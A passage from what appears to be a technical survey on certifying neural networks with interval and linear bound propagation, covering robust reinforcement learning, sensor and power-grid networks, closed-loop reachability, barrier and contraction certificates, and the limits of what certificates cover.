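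Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, train networks to pass this test. Their method, RADIAL-RL, adds a penalty for overlapping intervals to the ordinary loss. For a DQN that takes action a, the penalty is the sum over all other actions y of

D(y) · max(0, upper(y) − lower(a) + D(y)/2),

where D(y) is the amount by which the value of a exceeds the value of y, or zero if it does not.

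Suppose the chosen action has value 10 and bounds [8.5, 11.5], and the alternative has value 6 and bounds [4.5, 7.5]. The intervals do not overlap, so the action is certified. The penalty is still 4 · (7.5 − 8.5 + 2) = 4, because the loss requires a margin of half the difference in value. If the alternative instead has value 9.9 and bounds [8.4, 11.4], the intervals overlap almost completely, but the penalty is only about 0.3, since confusing two almost equally good actions does little harm.

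The test can also run while the controller is in use. If every reading is within ε of the truth, the true state lies in the box of radius ε around the readings. When the intervals do not overlap on that box, the controller takes the same action it would take with perfect sensors. IBP is often fast enough to run this check at every step.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-RL on four Atari games, training the networks to withstand changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel. None of the ordinary DQN's actions could be certified at this radius. Under attack, its score in Pong fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The table compares RADIAL-DQN with SA-DQN, an earlier robust training method.

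| Game | Actions certified at 1/255, SA-DQN | Actions certified at 1/255, RADIAL-DQN | Score under attack at 5/255, SA-DQN | Score under attack at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 97.6% | 98.1% | 1,130 | 1,183 |
| Freeway | 100% | 99.8% | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| Pong | 100% | 89.4% | −19.8 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | 60.2% | 99.4% | 3,350 | 23,820 |

In Pong, every action of SA-DQN is certified for pixel changes of up to 1/255, yet the network loses almost every point when pixels can change by 5/255. RADIAL-DQN has fewer certified actions but keeps its perfect score at 5/255. A certificate for one radius gives no information about larger ones. The share of certified actions also counts every possible change of action as a failure, even when the alternative is just as good.

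To estimate how much reward an agent could lose when perturbations change its actions, Oikarinen and colleagues propose the Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, the program uses the bounds to list every action that a perturbation might cause, takes the one with the lowest value, and repeats this from the resulting state. The result is not a guaranteed minimum, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest total reward. Finding a guaranteed minimum requires trying all sequences of possible actions, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the game. In a small test on the start of Freeway, the greedy estimate matched the exhaustive one at three perturbation sizes. At two others, it matched on 37 of 40 episodes and was too high on the other three.

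This estimate can also be far too pessimistic when the bounds are loose. A network trained with standard A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 21 in Pong under attack at 1/255, but its greedy worst-case score was −21. Its true worst case could lie almost anywhere between these scores, because the attack only tried to change actions and did not look for the most harmful ones.

A robot's motors take continuous commands, so there are no separate actions whose intervals could be kept apart. For these controllers, RADIAL-RL bounds the centre of the distribution from which the network draws its command. Training then raises the lower bound on the probability of commands that worked well and lowers the upper bound for those that worked badly. In tests under attack at a radius of 0.15, which do not certify performance, a simulated walking robot trained this way scored 3,895, compared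 with 670 after ordinary training.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" because the training provides no certificates for unseen data, so each new observation needs its own check. The perturbation set also matters. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tests changes that a small pixel-by-pixel box does not cover, such as shifts in brightness and contrast or a rotated picture. It reports that ordinary agents can withstand these changes better than agents trained with RADIAL or SA-DQN.

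### Choosing a radio channel despite jamming

*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a radio link under attack by three jammers. Separate networks choose the frequency channel, the transmission power and the modulation (how the signal encodes data). Their inputs include the measured jamming power, which can be wrong by up to 10 watts per jammer. The method computes intervals for the action values, applies a function that compresses them, and penalises any overlap between the best action's interval and the others.

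In simulations with perfect measurements, the resulting controller had 2.38% lower throughput than an ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues then ran it 200 times at each level of random measurement error and report that errors within the 10-watt limit did not change its decisions. The controller agreed with the ordinary controller's error-free decisions about 83% of the time. The disagreements show that training for separated intervals changed the policy, but they are not necessarily mistakes, because a different action may be equally good.

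Random errors are a weak test of the worst case, and the interval calculation does not make up for this. For affine layers, an appendix to the study multiplies every weight by the lower input bound to get the lower output bound, and by the upper input bound to get the upper one. This is wrong for negative weights. For x1 − x2, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the rule gives [0, 0], while the true range is [−1, 1]. If the software follows the printed rule, separated intervals do not prove that the action stays the same. Using centres and radii, or swapping the bounds wherever a weight is negative, would fix this.

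### A bound on a fuel sensor's error

A virtual sensor in an engine can use readings from other sensors to estimate how much fuel was injected. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a network to do this in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*. The network has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, so it is small enough for an engine controller. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. Based on the noise they observed, Wong and colleagues let each reading from the first sensor vary by 1% and the reading from the second by 0.1%.

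For a regression network, bounds on the output translate directly into a bound on the error. If the true quantity is y and the estimate must lie between l and u, the squared error is at most

max((l − y)², (u − y)²).

Training can minimise this expression just as it minimises a classifier's worst-case loss, and IBP could supply l and u. Wong and colleagues instead used a tighter method based on duality, which turns a maximisation problem into a minimisation problem where every solution gives a valid upper bound on the original maximum. They did not report results for IBP. Because the network was small, they could also compute the exact worst case for all 1,000 test examples in 15 to 20 minutes.

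The table shows the average relative error on the test set.

| Training | No noise | Random noise | Attack | Exact worst case | Duality bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| Random noise added | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| On the duality bound | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |

Training on the bound reduces the worst-case error from about 46% to 16.5%. It also reduces the looseness of the duality bound from about 4.5 percentage points to 0.3. IBP training had a similar effect on image classifiers.

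The guarantee of 16.5% is an average over the test set, so it does not limit the error of any single estimate. For injections in the lowest fifth of the range, the same network's average worst-case error is 34.5%. The guarantee also covers only noise around the 1,000 test examples. Limiting the error of every estimate would require verifying a property over a whole region of readings, as for the aircraft controller.

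Whether this network is the better choice depends on the noise. Under random noise its average error is 10.9%, compared with 8.8% for the ordinary network. Real sensor noise is not chosen to maximize the error, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuel sensor may never encounter an adversarial input. The network trained on the bound is preferable if the engine must tolerate sensor errors that happen to combine badly, for example because several readings drift in the same direction.

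Accuracy typically matters more for large injections, so Wong and colleagues trained another network with the ordinary loss on all the data and the worst-case loss only on the upper 40% of the range. On that part, its average error is about 3% without noise and provably at most 10.69% with noise, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for the ordinary network. Over the whole range, the new network's error without noise is 6.53%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's.

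### Energy in a learned pendulum model

Engineers sometimes train a network to predict how a physical system will move. Its predictions should obey the laws of physics, even when they are slightly inaccurate. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, study a pendulum that loses energy through friction. The network takes the position and angular velocity of the pendulum and predicts their values one time step later. With mass m, length l, height h, angular velocity ω and gravitational acceleration g, the energy is

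E = m·g·h + ½·m·l²·ω².

The property is that the predicted state never has more energy than the current one.

This is hard for plain intervals because the two energies rise and fall together. As a simplified example, suppose the energy is ½ω², the current velocity ω lies between 0.98 and 1.02, and the network correctly predicts a next velocity of 0.99ω. The energy then falls by about 2% from every starting velocity. Interval arithmetic, however, bounds the two energies separately. The predicted energy is at most 0.510, when ω is 1.02, and the current energy is at least 0.480, when ω is 0.98. The interval bound therefore allows an increase of 0.030, even though ω cannot have both values at once.

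Splitting the velocity range into five equal parts is enough to prove the property here. With less friction or a shorter time step, the system loses less energy per step, so the parts have to be narrower. A real proof also has to account for the other state variables and the looseness that the network adds to the bounds.

Qin and colleagues avoid most of this loss by bounding the energy change as one expression. They compute intervals for every neuron, then set up an optimisation problem to find the largest possible increase in energy. The problem replaces each ReLU with linear bounds and uses a matrix X to represent the products of all pairs of inputs and outputs, including the squared velocities. Each entry of X must stay within bounds computed from the intervals. A further condition links the entries by requiring that, for any weighted sum of the inputs and outputs, the square computed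 from X is at least the true square. These conditions allow some impossible combinations, but they make the problem convex, so a solver can find its maximum efficiently. If the maximum is below zero, the property holds.

The method proved the property throughout a box of radius 0.02 for 70.00% of the test points. A search over a fine grid of 239,000 states found no violation for 73.98%. Loose bounds therefore account for at most four percentage points of the unproved cases. For the remaining 26% of points, the network predicts an increase in energy somewhere in the box. The method was about ten times faster than the grid search, whose running time rises steeply with the number of state variables.

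Qin and colleagues also compared this network, trained with an extra penalty to encourage correct energy behaviour, with one trained only to predict the next state. The two had similar prediction errors on test data, but at a radius of 0.06 the method proved the energy property for 64% of the test points on the first network and 35% on the second. Both networks then predicted 200 steps in a row, with each prediction fed back as the next input. The first network's predictions followed the simulated pendulum more closely and came to rest, while the second's kept swinging. This is only one pair of networks, but it shows that checking the energy property can reveal a fault that test error misses.

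A network can satisfy the energy property and still predict inaccurately. One that always predicts a pendulum hanging at rest would satisfy it everywhere, because no state has less energy. As with the constant classifiers described earlier, an evaluation also has to check prediction error.

### Power grids

Grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping voltages, line currents and generator outputs within their limits. The equations are nonlinear and slow to solve for many levels of demand. A trained neural network can estimate the answer much faster, but its estimate may break one of these limits.

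Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, add the worst violation over the whole range of possible demands to the training loss. They compute it with linear bound propagation rather than plain intervals. They test on grids with 57 to 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). A single proof can cover the whole range of demands, whereas the fuel sensor's guarantee covered only noise around test examples.

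How easily such a network can be verified depends on what it predicts. In one design, the network outputs the generators' power and voltage settings, and a separate solver then computes the values for the rest of the grid. This keeps the network small and, if the solver succeeds, balances supply and demand exactly. However, the solver works by repeated approximation, so standard bound propagation cannot pass through it to check the limits elsewhere in the grid.

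The other design outputs the voltage at every bus as a pair of numbers. The line currents are linear functions of these outputs, and the power at each bus is a sum of products of voltages and currents. Bounds can pass through these formulas. To check one line, the verifier needs only the four outputs for the buses at its ends.

Even so, plain interval bounds on a line current can be very loose because the current depends on the difference between two similar voltages. Suppose the current is 20·(v1 − v2), with both voltages between 0.98 and 1.02. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.8 to 0.8. If the network's two voltages rise and fall together and never differ by more than 0.01, the true current stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Linear bound propagation preserves much of this relationship between the voltages.

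However, predicting every voltage gives the network more outputs, which loosens the bounds and slows training. Small errors in the voltages also imply a slightly different demand from the one the network received. Giraud and colleagues accept an imbalance of up to 1% across the whole system, but positive and negative errors at different buses can cancel in that total, so they also report the average absolute error per bus.

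Networks trained on the bounds had substantially smaller worst-case violations than ordinary networks, with little loss of accuracy. Giraud and colleagues say they are the first to verify all operating limits for networks of this size. Where a bound stays within the limit, it proves that no violation can occur. Elsewhere a violation may still occur, but the bound proves how large it could be, and an operator could use that maximum to leave a safety margin.

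## Certifying a controlled system over time

Whether a car hits an obstacle depends on a long series of controller outputs, because each action changes the state that the controller reads next. A proof about such a closed loop needs a model of the plant (the physical system under control) as well as the network. The proof can fail even when each step looks easy on its own, because the bounds from one step become the inputs to the next, and any looseness in them carries forward.

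### Following a box through time

Let f(x, u) be the plant's next state when it is in state x and the controller takes action u. The basic procedure starts from a box X_0 of possible starting states and repeats four steps:

1. Bound the controller's output over the current box X_t. The result is a box U_t of actions.
2. Bound f(x, u) for every x in X_t and every u in U_t. The result is the next box, X_(t+1).
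3. Check that X_(t+1) does not overlap the unsafe region.
4. Continue from X_(t+1) until the time limit, or horizon.

If no box overlaps the unsafe region, no trajectory from X_0 enters it at any of the checked times. The same boxes can prove that the system reaches a goal region, if the last box lies entirely inside it. The procedure is sound by the same argument as IBP, with time steps in place of layers.

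*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) sets out this loop in a general form. Any sound network verifier, including IBP, can do step 1, and any interval tool for dynamical systems can do step 2. Most plants move continuously, while the controller updates its action only at fixed times. Step 2 must therefore bound the state throughout the time between updates, because a vehicle that is clear of an obstacle at two consecutive updates could still hit its corner in between.

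### When the bounds ignore the feedback

The controller u = −0.5x halves the state of the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) at each step, so from [−1, 1] the true set of states after five steps is about [−0.03, 0.03].

The procedure above gives much wider bounds. Over [−1, 1] the controller's output lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding this to x gives [−1.5, 1.5]. That interval includes the result of x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the controller applies u = 0.5 only at x = −1. The calculation in effect allows any action from the controller's range at any state, and the worst action always pushes the state outwards. The radius grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and reaches about 7.6 after five steps, 243 times the true value.

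This is dependency loss, which occurs because the current state affects the next one both directly, with weight +1, and through the controller, with weight −0.5. Each step multiplies the true radius by |1 − 0.5| = 0.5, but bounding the two effects separately multiplies the computed radius by |1| + |−0.5| = 1.5. Better control can even loosen the bounds. With u = −x, the plant reaches zero in one step, but the computed radius doubles.

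Substituting the controller into the dynamics before computing bounds removes the loss of precision. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), for which interval arithmetic gives exact bounds.

Splitting the starting interval [−1, 1] only delays the growth of the bounds. If it is cut into 100 equal pieces, each piece starts 100 times narrower but still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so it is as wide as the original interval after about 11 steps. Splitting again at every step works better. If a program encloses all the current pieces in one box and cuts that box into k equal pieces, the box's radius changes by a factor of 0.5 + 1/k per step, so three pieces are enough to make it shrink. With n state variables, the same scheme needs k^n pieces at every step.

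### Substituting a neural network

A neural controller has no single short formula to substitute, but linear bound propagation provides an upper and a lower one. The network

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

computes the same controller, −0.5x. On a box [−r, r], both ReLUs are unstable. The upper line for ReLU(−x) is 0.5(r − x), and the lower line for ReLU(x) is αx, with α between 0 and 1. Together they give

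x + u ≤ 0.25r + (0.75 − 0.5α)x,

which is at most (1 − 0.5α)r on the box. The lower bound mirrors it.

| Bounds on the controller | Change in radius per step | Radius after five steps from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | × 1.5 | 7.59 |
| Linear, α = 0 | × 1 | 1 |
| Linear, α = 0.5 | × 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Linear, α = 1 | × 0.5 | 0.03 |
| True range | × 0.5 | 0.03 |

The slope at a single neuron therefore determines whether the box shrinks. Even the worst of these linear bounds keeps the box from growing, because it preserves some information about which way the controller pushes in each state.

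### Bounding each face of the box

In continuous time, a method that takes less computation can recover part of this link. A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. The upper bound on a state variable therefore has to rise only as fast as the variable can rise on the face where it equals that bound. The variable's value is fixed on that face, so the controller's output varies less there than over the whole box.

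*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) builds on this idea with mixed monotone reachability. The method replaces the plant's n equations with 2n, one for the lower bound and one for the upper bound of each state variable. In each equation, variables that increase the rate of change take one end of their intervals, and variables that decrease it take the other. A single simulation of the doubled system then gives bounds that enclose every trajectory of the original.

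This method uses CROWN to bound the controller. CROWN computes linear formulas for the network over the whole box, and the program evaluates them separately on each face. The plant's state is still a plain box, so the proof uses both linear bounds and intervals.

The main test used a vehicle with four state variables, which were its two position coordinates, heading and speed. Its controller, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, imitates a slower optimisation-based controller that steers around a circular obstacle. Evaluating the formulas face by face gave much smaller boxes than using one range of actions for the whole box. Running CROWN again for every face took much longer and tightened the boxes only slightly.

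Harapanahalli and colleagues later timed the method on 1.25 seconds of this vehicle's driving. The starting positions filled a square with sides of 0.2, and the heading and speed could each vary by 0.01 either way. With a coarse division of the starting box, the calculation took 1.85 seconds, longer than the drive itself, and the final set's enclosing box had a volume of 1.99. With more calls to CROWN, the volume fell to 0.80, but the calculation took 4.27 seconds.

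### Interaction-aware analysis

Bounding face by face still treats the plant and the controller as separate on each face. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, show what this loses with a linear example:

dx1/dt = −2·x1 + x2
dx2/dt = x1 − 2·x2 + u, with u = −3·x1 − 3·x2.

This system settles to zero even without the controller, and the controller only makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box |x1| ≤ p, |x2| ≤ q that no trajectory leaves.

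No such proof exists if we use one range of actions for the whole box. At the point (0, q) on the upper face, that range includes u = 3q, which the controller actually applies at the opposite point, (0, −q). The rate of change of x2 would then be −2q + 3q = q, so the trajectory would seem to leave the box.

On the upper face alone, where x2 = q, the action is at most −3q + 3p. The rate of x2 is then at most p − 2q − 3q + 3p = 4p − 5q, which is not positive if p/q is at most 1.25. Substituting the controller into the equation for x2 before bounding gives dx2/dt = −2·x1 − 5·x2, which is at most 2p − 5q on the same face, so the limit on p/q rises to 2.5. In either case, the equation for x1 requires p/q to be at least 0.5.

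| Treatment of the controller | Boxes proved safe to stay in |
|---|---|
| One range for the whole box | none |
| A separate range on each face | p/q from 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Substituted into the dynamics | p/q from 0.5 to 2.5 |

For a nonlinear plant, the interaction-aware method first bounds the plant's partial derivatives over the box. It then inserts CROWN's linear formulas for the network and adds up all the coefficients of each state variable before looking for the worst corner. Opposing effects of plant and controller can cancel in that sum. How well they cancel depends on how tight the derivative bounds are, and these loosen as the box grows. Over 1.5 seconds on a vehicle like the one above, the basic version gave tighter bounds than the face-by-face method at first and looser bounds later. Computing both and keeping their overlap gave tighter bounds than either method alone.

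The table compares run times with POLAR and JuliaReach, two tools that track the state with polynomials instead of boxes.

| System | State variables | Horizon | Interval method | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 0.40 s | 1.39 s | 0.26 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 0.24 s | 43.7 s | not attempted |
| Oscillator with a rotating actuator | 4 | 5 s | 5.59 s | 0.14 s | 0.69 s |
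| Platoon of 50 vehicles | 200 | 1.5 s | 2.42 s | 4,256 s | failed |

The face-by-face method was enough for the cruise control and docking proofs. For the oscillator, Jafarpour and colleagues combined both methods and also tracked the sum and difference of two state variables, which cuts off the corners of the box. On the platoon, which they list as a test of speed, the interaction-aware method took 46 seconds and produced tighter boxes than the face-by-face method.

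The system with 200 state variables is an easier test of network verification than its size suggests, because only the lead vehicle has a neural controller, with four inputs, and a simple formula controls the others. The POLAR and JuliaReach runs, however, left out the disturbances and the acceleration limit, which made their problem simpler.

Jafarpour and colleagues could not verify the remaining benchmarks in the same collection, because the looseness in the bounds built up over long horizons. Their theorem also assumes that the equations for the bounds are solved exactly, but in the experiments they solved them numerically in small steps. A strict proof would also have to bound the error from these steps.

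### Splitting where the box grows

Harapanahalli and colleagues derive a formula for how far the computed bounds can lie from a true trajectory. It has the form

e^(ct)·(initial width) + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c)·(error of the network bounds + effect of disturbances),

with constants in front of the last two terms. The number c is the rate at which the doubled system expands. It belongs to the bounds and not to the plant, so it can be positive even when every real trajectory settles down. If it is negative, the effect of the initial width dies away. If it is positive, both terms grow exponentially, and narrower starting boxes and tighter network bounds only reduce what the exponential multiplies.

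Since c varies from place to place, it makes sense to split the box only where and when it is expanding. For each control interval, the algorithm advances a box through a small part of the interval and estimates how wide it will be by the end of the interval. If that width would exceed a chosen limit, the algorithm goes back and halves the box in every coordinate. The smaller boxes can reuse CROWN's formulas for the larger box that contains them, so splitting does not always require another run of the network verifier.

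The gain was modest on the vehicle, where the run time fell from 4.27 to 3.33 seconds and the volume fell from 0.80 to 0.79. The gain was larger on a linear plant with two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with 15 hidden neurons. The initial set had an area of 0.25 and the horizon was five steps.

| Method | Run time | Area of final set |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided splitting | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
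| Mixed monotone method, uniform splitting | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
| ReachLP, uniform splitting | 3.15 s | 0.0100 |
| ReachLipBnB | 3.68 s | 0.0120 |

ReachLP, a method for linear plants, also uses linear bounds on the network, while ReachLipBnB uses Lipschitz constants. Contraction-guided splitting took about a quarter of ReachLP's time, and its estimate of the reachable set was a quarter smaller. But with n state variables, each cut produces 2^n pieces, which is 4 here, 16 for the vehicle and 1,024 for a system with ten state variables.

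### Training for a longer horizon

A controller whose bounds grow slowly can be verified for more steps, so it helps to include the bounds in training. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) does this for proofs over a fixed number of steps, K. Its plant model is a ReLU network, so K steps of the closed loop form one deep network, and α,β-CROWN bounds its output. These proofs therefore rely on linear bounds, with splitting where needed, although the reachable set at a given step is usually a box.

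The training loss adds a penalty whenever such a box overlaps the unsafe region. If a state variable must avoid the interval [a, b] and its bounds are l and u, the penalty can be

max(0, u − a) · max(0, b − l).

It is zero exactly when the two intervals share at most an endpoint. Training starts with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it. A change that makes step 30 safe can make step 10 unsafe again, so the program also stores starting regions that came close to the unsafe region at earlier steps and keeps training on them.

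Bounding all K steps in one pass takes too much memory for long horizons. Wu and colleagues therefore draw a box after a stretch of steps and start the next stretch from it. Each new box can cause wrapping, but training on these bounds encourages controller behaviour that keeps the bounds tight. The program trains further controllers for any starting regions that remain unproved. In use, the starting state determines which controller runs.

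The table compares the resulting controllers with five earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning. The number of verified steps is the longest horizon for which the proof covers every starting state.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best earlier method | Average reward | Best earlier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
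| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Reward is clearly lower on lane following, and slightly lower or unchanged on the other tasks. Requiring the proof to cover every starting state also understates the earlier methods' performance on lane following, where α,β-CROWN proved between 88.5% and 99.8% of their starting regions safe for the full 80 steps.

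Loose bounds explain much of the gap between observed and proven safety in other cases. For the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles, one earlier method kept the system safe for 50 steps from 99.6% of the sampled starting states, but the verifier could not prove any starting region safe for that long.

An episode lasts 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3% and 16% of it. In tests, the new controllers also stayed safe for all 500 steps from each of ten million sampled starting states, but their safety beyond the verified horizon has not been proven. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than one for all time.

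### Guarantees for all time

Proving a system safe for all time requires an invariant set, meaning a set in which every state moves to a state that is also in the set. If an invariant set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system always stays safe. Proving that a set is invariant takes only one step of bounding. In the scalar example, the linear bounds with α = 1 show that [−1, 1] moves into [−0.5, 0.5], so a state that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. Separate intervals give [−1.5, 1.5] for the same step, which is too loose to prove this. Loose bounds can therefore still make the proof fail, but the looseness does not accumulate over many steps.

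Boxes are often the wrong shape for an invariant set, and a barrier function B can describe more general shapes. B must be at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and whenever B(x) ≤ 0, its value at the next state must also be at most zero. The set where B ≤ 0 is then invariant. A Lyapunov function V can be used to prove that the system also approaches a target. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. Either function can be a neural network, and the verifier must then prove an inequality over a region of states.

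Interval bounds are hard to use near the target. In the scalar example, V = x² is a Lyapunov function because one step changes it by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x². On an interval [a, b] of positive states, bounding the two terms separately allows a change of up to 0.25b² − a², which is negative only if b is less than 2a. Four intervals are enough to cover the states from 0.1 to 1, but no interval containing zero can pass this test, however small it is. The proof therefore has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and handle it another way, for example by simplifying the expression to −0.75x² before bounding it.

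In practice too, plain intervals can fall short, as when IBP with splitting proved none of the control-system certificates in the 2026 verification competition.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a property called contraction. A system contracts on a region if any two nearby trajectories in it approach each other at a rate of at least c, under a distance measure that can vary with the state. One network learns the controller and another learns the distance measure. A region passes if, at every state in it, averaging a certain n × n matrix with its transpose gives a matrix with no positive eigenvalue.

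Linear bound propagation handles the part of the proof that involves the networks by computing an interval for every entry of this matrix over the region. The program then has to check all matrices within those intervals. A theorem by the mathematician Jiří Rohn shows that an exact check needs only 2^n matrices, or 1,024 for ten state variables. Trying every combination of endpoints would require more than 10^30.

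The form in which the program writes the condition also matters. With one state variable, the condition is

2θ(w + θ(J + c)) ≤ 0,

where θ determines the distance measure, w is the rate at which θ changes, and J is the derivative of the closed-loop dynamics. Let θ lie in [0.5, 1], w in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on this expression gives [−5, 0], which proves the condition. If the program multiplies out the brackets first, θ appears more often and the result is [−5.75, 1.5], which does not.

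The test system was a quadrotor with ten state variables. The region included positions within 10 and velocities within 5 of the centre in each direction, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. Training began on a small region and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero. After 644 seconds, the condition held on the full region, divided into 100 parts.

This does not yet show that the quadrotor stays in the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that it follows a planned trajectory for all time, with an error that shrinks exponentially, provided that a tube around the trajectory lies inside the region. As a simple check, they suggest using a ball around each planned state as the tube. The limits on roll and pitch restrict the ball's radius to 0.39 radians. The settings for the distance measure then reduce the permitted starting error by a factor of √50, to at most 0.056 in all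 ten variables combined. For roll alone, this is about three degrees. The true tube could allow larger starting errors but is hard to compute.

In simulations, the quadrotor recovered from random starting states throughout the region. Some trajectories left the region and returned, so the theorem does not explain their success. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave a proof of invariance, and limits on the strength of the control inputs, to future work.

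### When the plant model is uncertain

All the methods so far take the plant model as given, apart from bounded disturbances. A Bayesian neural network instead represents uncertainty about the plant with a probability distribution over its weights. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network as the plant model, with random noise added at each step. It certifies a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal region within N steps while avoiding all unsafe states.

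The calculation runs backwards from the goal. It divides the state space into cells and gives goal cells the value 1. For every other cell, it works out the value at one time step from the values at the next:

1. Bound the actions that the controller takes anywhere in the cell.
2. Draw a list of weights from the distribution and widen each weight to a small interval.
3. Bound the next state for every state in the cell, every such action, every weight in these intervals, and noise up to a fixed size.
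4. Keep this box of weights if every cell that the next state could fall in has a value of at least v.

Boxes cover the states, the actions and the weights. Because weights and neuron values both vary, each multiplication in the plant model is between two intervals. The proof relies on interval bounds, and the overall probabilities come from adding up those of the weight boxes that pass.

After many draws, the new value of the cell is

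v · 0.99^n · (total probability of the kept weight boxes),

where overlapping boxes count only once and n is the number of state variables. The factor 0.99 is the chance that the noise in one variable stays within the assumed size. For example, if v is 0.9, n is 2 and the kept weights have a total probability of 0.8, the cell's value is 0.71. Every step costs at least the noise factor, so with two state variables a state that needs ten steps to reach the goal cannot have a value above 0.82.

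Wicker and colleagues also trained the controller to increase this lower bound. For starting states close to the goal, they compared the certified probability with the share of 100 simulated runs that succeeded.

| System | Simulated, before | Certified, before | Simulated, after | Certified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck, open space | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Car, zigzag course | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
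| Hovercraft, open space | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

This training improved the puck's controller itself. For the car and the hovercraft, every simulated run had already succeeded before the training, so their certified values rose because the bounds became tighter.

The bounds are much weaker around obstacles. When an obstacle was between the puck and the goal, the cells directly behind it had a certified probability of 0, although simulated trajectories from there went around the obstacle and reached the goal. The rule in step 4 probably contributes, since a box of next states that touches even one unsafe cell fails completely.

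Dividing the state space into cells also limits how many state variables the method can handle. Wicker and colleagues included a simulated car with 25 state variables, but divided only those that affect safety. The detailed results for this car cover a single step and certify only that the chosen action does not move the car away from the goal.

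## Checking what a certificate covers

The simulated-car certificate at the end of the previous section covers only a single step. Every certificate has limits of this kind, and they are often not apparent from the headline figure. Anyone who relies on a certificate has to compare what the verifier proved with the conditions in which the network will run.

### The altered inputs

Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers against every combination of listed synonyms, so the value of the certificate depends on the list. They adapted their list from an earlier attack that replaced one word at a time and looked up the neighbours of the current word, not the original. A word could change several times and drift away from its meaning, since chains of neighbours link even "good" and "bad". To prevent this, they allowed only direct neighbours of the original word.

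Allowing only direct neighbours as substitutes limits the drift in meaning but doesn't remove it. A chain of neighbours connects "good" to "bad", so some direct neighbours along it must differ in meaning. If swapping one for the other changes the correct label, a classifier certified to give both texts the same label must get at least one of them wrong.

The list also has no neighbours for 24,389 words, almost half the vocabulary, so the certificate covers no change to those words.

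Numerical inputs can have a similar mismatch. An IBP certificate usually limits the change to each input separately, while an attacker may face a different limit, such as one on the total change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a general rule. The p-norm of a change δ is (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p), which becomes the largest single change as p grows to infinity. If a certificate covers every change with a p-norm up to r, and the attacker's limit is on the q-norm, then with d inputs the certificate is only sure to cover attacks up to a size of

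min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

For an image with 784 pixels and a box of radius 0.1, the corners of the box are at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the centre, but changing one pixel of the central image by 0.11 moves it outside the box. A certificate for straight-line distances up to 1 covers simultaneous changes to all pixels only up to 1/28, or about 0.036 each. Neither kind of certificate is likely to cover a small rotation of the picture, which can change many pixels by a lot.

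### The plant and the noise

A proof about a controller also depends on equations for the plant. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, check controllers with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. To show that a system settles, they bound the rate at which a Lyapunov function V changes:

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)),

where u is the controller and f is the plant model. Lean can confirm that this rate is negative for the given f. It cannot confirm that f describes the real machine, which takes measurements.

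A proof with some margin can tolerate some error in the model. Suppose the bound shows that dV/dt is at most −m throughout a region, and that the real rate of change of each state variable x_i differs from the model by at most δ_i. The real dV/dt is then at most

−m + Σ |∂V/∂x_i| · δ_i,

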